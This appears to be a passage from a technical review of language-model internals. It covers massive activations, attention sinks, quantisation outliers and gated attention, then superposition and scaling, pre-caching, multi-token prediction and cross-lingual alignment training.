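Larger language models often contain activations far bigger than the rest, some thousands of times the typical value. Researchers have trained models with much weaker extremes that perform as well or slightly better, so such large values don't seem necessary for good performance. They had looked important because, in early comparisons, extreme values spread through more of the network as models became larger and predicted text better, and removing them ruined the models.

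### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the activations that takes large values on many tokens. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) counts a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reaches 6 in at least 25 per cent of layers and at 6 per cent of token positions.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single number, at one coordinate of one token, whose magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a short text qualify. They occur at two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The researchers also found 10 outlier dimensions in this model and 25 in Llama 2 13B,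 but none of these contained the massive activations.

An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend to something. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it.

Massive activations and sinks usually occur at the same tokens, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Before each attention step, most models rescale every token's vector to a fixed length. Suppose a vector of 4,096 numbers contains one value of 2,000, and the others are about 0.2. Rescaling it to a length of 64 reduces the large value to about 64 and the others to about 0.006. Tokens with the same massive activation therefore give attention heads almost the same input, which the heads can learn to pick out.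 Consistent with this, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and together with it in Llama.

### An apparent transition at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues came across the outlier dimensions while trying to run models with 8-bit integers, which take half the memory of 16-bit numbers. This conversion is a form of quantisation. The simplest version divides each value by the largest one and rounds:

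$$x_{int8} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max|x|}\right).$$

If the largest value is 2, the steps are 0.016 apart. If it is 60, they are 0.47 apart, and everything below 0.24 rounds to zero.

Using 8-bit integers with a separate scale for each vector raised the perplexity of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 13.30 to 14.13. It raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 16.48, making the larger model worse than the smaller one. When Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits, the larger model's perplexity returned to 12.45.

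The outliers spread smoothly as perplexity fell, though their spread looks sudden when plotted against model size. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of affected token positions from 35 to 75 per cent. The number of outlier dimensions also rose steadily as perplexity fell, but its relationship with size was irregular. Dettmers and colleagues conclude that size is only one of several factors in the emergence of outliers.

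The jump between the 6-billion-parameter and 6.7-billion-parameter models may reflect differences in training as well as size, because the first was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the second came from Meta. The fixed threshold of 6 can also make gradual growth look abrupt.

Setting at most seven outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1 per cent. So the outliers correlated with the models' ability, and the models depended on them. Many claims about internal properties rest on only these two kinds of evidence.

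### Training choices that reduce the fragility

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) asked whether quantisation has to harm large models so much. They trained models of one design from scratch, varying weight decay, dropout, gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) and the 16-bit number format. Quantisation barely harmed models with 410 million parameters, so they compared these training choices in models with 6 billion.

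After quantisation, the model trained with a weight decay of 0.1 lost an average of 0.09 per cent of its benchmark performance, compared with 1.36 per cent for a weight decay of 0.001. Gradient clipping also reduced the loss, and more dropout increased it. Models trained in the fp16 format lost more than those trained in bf16, which covers a wider range of values. Before quantisation, all the models performed similarly except the one with the most dropout.

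The researchers then used the best settings to train models of up to 52 billion parameters. On three benchmarks, quantisation lowered the largest model's performance by only 0.01 per cent, whereas Meta's OPT-66B had lost about 42 per cent. So a model well above the supposed transition can avoid the problem.

This result shows that size alone doesn't make a model fragile. However, the largest effects in the controlled comparison were below 2 per cent, so the four training choices may explain only part of OPT's collapse. The study is also weak evidence about outlier dimensions. Ahmadian and colleagues found none in any of their variants with the threshold of 6, and the adapted definitions they tried did not clearly predict which models were fragile.

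*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) provides more direct evidence on massive activations. Their peak size varied roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. The coordinates involved also depend on chance. Three copies of Pythia 410M with different random starting points had no coordinate in common among their three largest.

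In the Pythia models, the ratio of the largest activation to the median rises with size, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but part of this trend could come from wider attention heads. The smallest Pythia model has heads of 64 dimensions and the largest has heads of 128. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in head width, doubling the width from 64 to 128 dimensions raised the largest activation from 2,112 to 3,818.

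Extreme values can also grow without any benefit. In the same 7-billion-parameter design, switching off weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse. Extreme values cause practical problems too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes values in Gemma 3 that exceeded the range of fp16 and became infinities.

### Constants stored as extreme values

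Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting the massive activations in Llama 2 to zero does far more damage than setting them to their average over many texts. When the activations were set to zero in the layer where they first appear, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. When they were set to their average, accuracy was 68.94 per cent. The 13-billion-parameter model behaved in the same way.

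The model uses the massive activation as a constant, so its exact value on a particular text hardly matters. Because the rest of the network has adapted to that constant, zeroing it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The effect of zeroing it is therefore weak evidence about whether a model needs extreme values to perform well.

To test this, the researchers gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra key and value, learned in training and independent of the text. A head could then attend to this extra key instead of a token. The modified model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but had no massive activations. They tried this only on a small GPT-2, so larger models needed a separate test.

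### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, ran such a test at Alibaba. They multiplied the output $Y$ of each attention head by a gate,

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW),$$

where $X$ is the current token's activation vector, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 switches off that part of the head's output. The table shows four models with 15 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 2.5 billion, after training on 400 billion tokens.

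| Model | Attention on first token (%) | Largest activation, average over layers | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| Gate on head output | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| Gate on values only | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 | 59.2 |
| Gate on head output, never below 0.5 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 | 60.1 |

The model with the weakest attention sink and the smallest extreme activations also performed best. The 201 million parameters added by the gates don't explain the gain, because adding 400 million parameters elsewhere lowered perplexity only to 5.964. A version with one gate per head, which added only 1.6 million parameters, reached 5.792. Gating also lowered perplexity in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, though only from 6.180 to 6.130. In that comparison, the gated and ungated models had the same number of parameters.

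The gate that could never close left the attention sink almost intact and still produced nearly half the improvement in perplexity, so we can't infer that sinks were limiting the ungated model's performance. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute functions that two consecutive linear steps can't.

### What sinks are for

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied one design choice at a time in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread sinks are.

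| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Additional rescaling of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Gate that depends on the current activations | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Gate with a learned but constant value | 10.1 | 42.2 | 1,922 |
| Training only on predictions after the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |

Perplexity didn't rise when massive activations shrank but attention sinks remained, or when sinks became rarer while massive activations grew tenfold. The fact that the two usually occur together therefore doesn't show that a model needs both.

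A gate whose value depended on the text almost eliminated sinks, while a constant gate did not. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude from this that a sink works as an improvised gate. By attending to a token that contributes little, a head can in effect switch itself off when its output would not be useful. The researchers also found that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby words, which may be why training without short contexts made sinks rarer.

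Others propose different benefits. McClendon and colleagues cite an argument by Barbero and colleagues that sinks stop the representations of different tokens from blending too much as they pass through the layers, and a proposal by Chen and colleagues that massive activations protect training. Every later token that attends to the sink sends a training signal back to it, and a large activation there weakens the accumulated signal. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) supports this proposal with an analysis of gating, which weakens the same signal and reduced massive activations in Pythia 410M. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks carry useful information, because completely removing them lowered performance, while moderately weakening them improved it.

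### Dependence and necessity

A trained model may depend on a property that an equally capable model, trained differently, does not need. Latent planning may also be such a property. Qwen3 14B relies on its planning features to choose "an", but another model might learn to choose the article differently.

However, the gated models have a substitute for the sink that does a similar job. These models are evidence that a model can switch off its heads without attending to the first token, but not that it could manage without switching them off at all. The evidence from GPT-2 with built-in constants has the same limitation. If a researcher defines a property too narrowly, a model with a substitute will appear to lack it, and something important may look like a by-product.

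Ablating the gates would not settle the question, because a model trained with gates would depend on them too. A better test would be a model with neither sinks nor any other way to switch off a head. The models trained only on later predictions came closest to this, because their sinks became rare without an added gate, but they may have developed a substitute that nobody has looked for.

The evidence that the quantisation problem is a by-product is stronger than the evidence that attention sinks are, because the controlled comparison of weight decay and number formats added no new mechanism. The size and location of massive activations also look like by-products, since they vary with weight decay and the random starting point.

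Whether two models have equal ability also depends on the test. Qiu and colleagues compared their 1.7-billion-parameter models on RULER, which tests how well models handle long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the length they were trained for, the ungated model scored 79.5 and the gated one 79.8. After the researchers extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens, the ungated model scored 31.7 at that length and the gated one 58.8. They suggest that the ungated model relied on attention sinks that could not adapt to the change.

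## What happens when the property is changed and the size is not?

Researchers have used training to change three properties that vary with model size: how much features interfere with each other, how much a model prepares for later words, and how similarly it represents different languages. All three changes affected performance, but the clearest effect was in a toy model, and the effects in real language models were small or depended on the task.

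### Room for features

A wider model has more room for its features, so they can interfere less with each other. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose this as an important reason larger models have lower loss. They tested the idea in a small artificial network adapted from *Toy Models of Superposition*.

The network receives a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Most of them are zero, because feature $i$ is active only with probability $p_i$. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and tries to reconstruct the original:

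$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(WW^{T}x + b), \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\|y-x\|^2.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Row $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. The network represents the feature if the row's length is close to 1 and does not represent it if the length is close to 0.

Weight decay controls how many features the network stores. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every row a little at each training step, so only the most common features keep long rows. The network represents roughly $m$ features with almost no interference and does not represent the rest. Liu, Liu and Gore call this weak superposition. When they reversed the sign of the weight decay, so that it pulled every row towards a length of 1, the network stored all $n$ features in overlapping directions, which is strong superposition. Among networks of the same width, trained on the same kind of data, those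 with stronger superposition had a lower loss.

Superposition also changed how much a network gained from extra width. Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from features the network does not represent, so the gain depends on how common the next few features are. If the frequency of feature $i$ is proportional to $i^{-1.2}$, the loss should ideally fall as $m^{-0.2}$, where $m$ is the width, so doubling the width would remove only 13 per cent of the loss.

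Under strong superposition, the loss comes mostly from interference. If a network stores $\nu$ features as directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap (the cosine of the angle between two directions) must be at least

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}},$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$ when there are many more features than dimensions. For 10,240 features, this minimum is 0.10 at a width of 100 and 0.05 at a width of 400. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so a network four times as wide can have about a quarter of the error.

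In trained networks with 10,240 features and widths $m$ from 8 to 1,024, the loss under strong superposition was roughly proportional to $1/m$. The exponent was −1.01, −1.0 or −0.89, depending on how quickly the features became rarer. Under weak superposition, only one of these three frequency distributions gave a power law. Even under strong superposition, the loss fell faster than $1/m$ when a few features were far more common than the rest.

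Liu, Liu and Gore then compared these results with four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding table as its direction. These models have far more tokens than dimensions, and none of the rows had a length near zero, so even the smallest models were in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. They also fitted the models' losses on four collections of text with

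$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is a separate constant for each family and collection. The best fit was $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the toy model's value of 1. At that exponent, going from the smallest Pythia model's width of 512 to the largest one's 5,120 would remove 88 per cent of the part of the loss that depends on width.

Random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so finding this value in real models doesn't show that training arranged the directions to reduce interference. The fit to the losses also can't separate the effects of width and depth, because models in these families usually get deeper as they get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that some of the loss comes from processing in the layers, and suggest that this part falls at a similar rate. They expect this part to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have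 mostly added depth.

They varied superposition only in the toy model. They suggest that encouraging superposition could help small language models match larger ones, and cite nGPT, a design that trains faster and fixes the length of a model's weight rows and activation vectors. But nGPT constrains more than the overlap between features, so it may train faster for another reason. In the experiment on 7-billion-parameter models described earlier, switching off weight decay made perplexity slightly worse, which suggests the opposite. However, that experiment did not measure superposition, and weight decay has many other effects.

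Reduced interference is therefore a plausible cause of the lower loss in wider models. It follows from geometry and works as predicted in the toy model, but we don't know how much of the gain it explains in real models.

### More skills or less interference?

A rival explanation is the quantisation hypothesis mentioned earlier, by which larger models have learned more separate skills. (It has nothing to do with storing activations as 8-bit integers.) Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that the $k$-th most useful skill helps with a proportion of predictions that falls as

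$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies, a model with the first $n$ skills has a loss of

$$L_n = L_\infty + c\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss with every skill and $c$ is a constant. If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to model size, and the loss falls smoothly with size even though the model gains skills one at a time.

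Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to tell whether a particular set of three bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. Small networks learned only the most common subtasks. Networks learned each subtask only above a rough minimum size, but the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly as size increased. When a network of fixed size was given more training examples, it also learned more of the rare subtasks, and its loss fell. In this task, the number of skills learned therefore explains the loss whether or not size changes.

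Language models fit the theory less neatly. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, as the theory predicts if smaller models lack a single skill needed to predict those tokens. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions rely on several skills, but they acknowledge that a smooth process with no separate skills might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run for each size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

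They also tried to find the skills directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouping those on which training would change the model's weights in similar ways. One group contained continuations of numerical sequences, which suggests a skill for counting upwards. The theory predicts that group size falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the theory, but also with many others. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss changes with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

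If larger models do better because they have more skills, a small model may have no representation of a rare concept, and steering it towards that concept can't help. If they do better because they have less interference, the small model may represent the concept but confuse it with others. Liu, Liu and Gore found that even small language models have a direction for every token, which favours the second explanation for individual words. But a small model could represent every word and still lack many of the circuits that choose between them, so both explanations could be right about different parts of the model.

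### Blocking the training signal from later words

A model that predicts the tenth token of a text reads activations from the nine earlier positions. During ordinary training, an error at the tenth token also adjusts the computation at those positions, which trains them to store information that later predictions need. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine blocked this adjustment, so each error changed only the computation at its own position. Their models could still read activations from earlier positions.

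Training does not reward a blocked model for pre-caching (computing something only because it will help later), so the difference in loss between the two kinds of model measures the benefit of pre-caching.

The researchers first checked the method on an artificial task in which a network sometimes had to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. An ordinary two-layer network computed each sine when the number arrived and added the results later. When the task required the sum at every position, the ordinary network's error was 0.0074, while the blocked network's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. Blocking therefore has a large effect on a task that requires pre-caching.

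The effect on ordinary text was much smaller. The table gives the loss of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models that the researchers trained from scratch.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Blocked | 3.40 |
| Blocked, but reading the stored activations of the normal model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the normal model's loss by 2.05, and the blocked model got 94 per cent of that reduction. Most of what GPT-2 gains from earlier text therefore doesn't require pre-caching. The third model only had to predict the next token, because another model had already done the preparation for later ones, but its loss was only 0.02 lower than the normal model's. Pre-caching therefore only slightly worsens a normal GPT-2's prediction of the next token.

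The blocked model was better than the normal one on the first few tokens of a text and then fell behind. The researchers trained these models on sequences of only 64 tokens, so the experiment can't show how much pre-caching helps over several pages.

Wu, Morris and Levine further trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without blocking. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between the two versions grew with model size, as one would expect if pre-caching explained part of the larger models' advantage. For example, if blocking raised a small model's loss by 0.02 and a large model's by 0.10, it would shrink the difference between their losses by 0.08.

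However, these runs began from pretrained checkpoints, which had already learned to pre-cache. The further training used about 640 million tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the original amount. If some of the old pre-caching survived, the measured gap is too small. The gap could also be too large if blocking disrupted existing circuits and the models had too little time to adapt. Larger models may have more such circuits, so the disruption could produce the trend with size even if models trained from scratch would not show it. The learning rate and batch size also differed between model sizes.

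Pre-caching is also a broader property than latent planning. A model that works out a person's age as soon as it reads their date of birth, because a later sentence may need it, is pre-caching but isn't choosing a word in advance. The GPT-2 result is good evidence that preparing for later tokens lowers the loss slightly at a fixed size, but the evidence that this preparation matters more in larger models is weaker.

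### Predicting several words at once

Training can also encourage a model to prepare for later words. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained models to predict the next two or four tokens at every position instead of only the next one. The predictions share most of the network, but each additional one has its own final layer. To keep the number of parameters equal, they removed one shared layer for each final layer they added. The trained model can still generate one token at a time without using the additional predictions.

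They trained models of six sizes on computer code. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt in two programming benchmarks.

| Parameters (billions) | MBPP, one token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, one token | HumanEval, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
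| 6.7 | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Predicting four tokens harmed the two smallest models and helped the two largest on both benchmarks. Small models may lack something they need to benefit from preparation, which would be an interaction of the kind described in the section on mediation. But the design may also have put them at a disadvantage, because predicting four tokens removes three shared layers, probably a larger fraction of a small model's depth. Predicting two tokens removes only one, and the 0.3-billion-parameter model then scored 1.7 on MBPP, almost the same as with ordinary training.

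The benefit was less consistent for natural language. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens, predicting two tokens at once made no difference on standard benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and predicting four made the results slightly worse. Both versions wrote somewhat better summaries than the ordinary model. On GSM8K mathematics problems, the two-token model beat the ordinary one after 200 billion tokens of training but fell behind it after 500 billion. The four-token model did worse than the ordinary one throughout.

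Experiments on small models suggest why the benefit might disappear. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models on children's stories and tested whether they could complete an invented name that had appeared earlier, a task that induction heads perform. Among models with up to 30 million parameters, those trained to predict two tokens at a time rather than one were far better at this. From 100 million parameters, the advantage disappeared because ordinary training was enough to produce the ability. Adding books to the training text also removed the advantage in all but the two smallest models. The researchers suggest that predicting more tokens helps a model form a circuit but is a disadvantage once the circuit exists, and they interpret the reversal on GSM8K in the same way.

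In another experiment, models had to simplify polynomial expressions. Changing the training objective improved accuracy more than increasing the model's size from 30 to 100 million parameters did.

None of these results shows that the models improved because they planned further ahead. Gloeckle and colleagues did not test their larger models for forward or backward planning. They suggest instead that the new objective gives more weight to important decisions. If one token determines what follows, such as the choice of method in a program, the tokens after it are hard to predict from before that choice. Errors on those later tokens therefore strengthen the training signal for making the right choice. By their count, predicting four tokens at a time gives such a choice a weight of 10, compared with 4 for an unimportant token. A model could improve by making these choices better, without representing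 any later word in advance.

Researchers are still developing objectives of this kind. *LightMTP* (2026) cites two other papers from 2026, one on predicting discrete concepts and one on predicting summaries of the coming text. To test whether such an objective helps by improving latent planning, researchers could run the "a" or "an" test from the Qwen3 study on models trained with and without it. If the models trained with it had stronger planning features and chose the right article more often, and suppressing those features removed the improvement, planning would be the likely cause.

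### Aligning languages in the middle layers

Models transfer skills better between languages that they represent similarly, but this may be because languages that are common in the training data have both better representations and better transfer. Liu and Niehues (2025) tested the connection in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* by training models to represent translations more similarly.

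They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, alternating between steps that taught a task and steps that aligned languages. In an alignment step, the model processed a batch of sentences and their translations, and the researchers averaged the activations in the middle layer over each sentence. For a sentence $s$ and its translation $t$, the loss was

$$L_{align} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_s,h_t)/\tau)}{\sum_v \exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_s,h_v)/\tau)},$$

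where $h$ is a sentence's average activation, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $v$ runs over the candidate translations in the batch and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss is low if a sentence is much closer to its own translation than to the others. For example, suppose there are 32 candidates, $\tau$ is 0.1 and each wrong candidate has a similarity of 0.5. The loss is 2.5 if the right translation has a similarity of 0.6, and 0.45 if it has a similarity of 0.9.

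One task was slot filling, in which a model picks out details such as a time or a place from a command. The researchers trained on five common languages and tested on fifteen others. The alignment steps paired English with five of those fifteen: Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog. The table gives F1 scores, and the last column shows how often a sentence's activations could be used to find its translation in another language, averaged over layers and language pairs.

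| Model | Training | Five task languages | Fifteen other languages | Five aligned languages | Translations found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Task only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 51.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Task and alignment | 77.0 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Task only | 76.3 | 53.5 | 41.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Task and alignment | 77.0 | 55.3 | 46.5 | 20.5 |

Alignment training improved transfer in both models, but the improvement didn't follow the measured similarity between languages. In Llama, the percentage of translations found nearly doubled while transfer to the fifteen languages rose by only 1.5 points. In Qwen, transfer rose by 1.8 points with no increase in similarity. Perhaps similarity increased in one layer or for a few languages and the average hid the change. The gains may also have come from the additional text that the alignment steps gave both models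 in the five languages that improved most. The ten languages without such text gained only 0.4 points on average.

A second task, machine translation, largely avoids this problem. Liu and Niehues used the same sentence pairs for the task and for alignment, so the comparison did not depend on additional text. They tested translation between English and three languages that were not in the fine-tuning data: Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian. Llama's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, rose from 15.5 to 17.0 for translation from English and from 31.8 to 32.3 for translation into English. Qwen's score rose from 14.6 to 14.7 from English and from 29.7 to 30.8 into English.

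In Qwen, alignment training raised the percentage of translations found on this task from 38.8 to 75.6, although some of the test sentences also appeared in the training data, which may inflate the second figure. So Qwen's transfer improved on slot filling even though measured similarity did not increase, and improved little or not at all on translation, where similarity increased greatly. Qwen's score on COMET, another measure of translation quality, also fell slightly in the languages it had been fine-tuned on. Liu and Niehues suggest that pairing everything with English suits Qwen less well because its original training was less centred on English.

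These experiments suggest that shared representations modestly improve transfer, mainly in Llama. They used one size of each model, so they can't show whether the effect is larger in bigger models. The gains were small for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, at 0.5 points on slot filling, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku's advantage in shared features was largest for these languages, if Chinese is typical of them.

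### Testing abstraction in the same way

A similar experiment could show whether representing concepts more abstractly improves performance. The experiment that removed a nonlinear step from Gemma 4 E2B comes close, but it measured how well probes transferred, not how well the model performed.

Researchers could instead reward one copy of a model during training for using the same truth direction in plain and negated statements, and train a second copy on the same statements without the reward. If the first copy answered more questions about unfamiliar negated statements correctly, greater abstraction would be a likely reason. Researchers could repeat the experiment at several model sizes to see whether small models gain as much as large ones. Linearity would need a separate test that rewards the model for making a property readable by a weighted sum.
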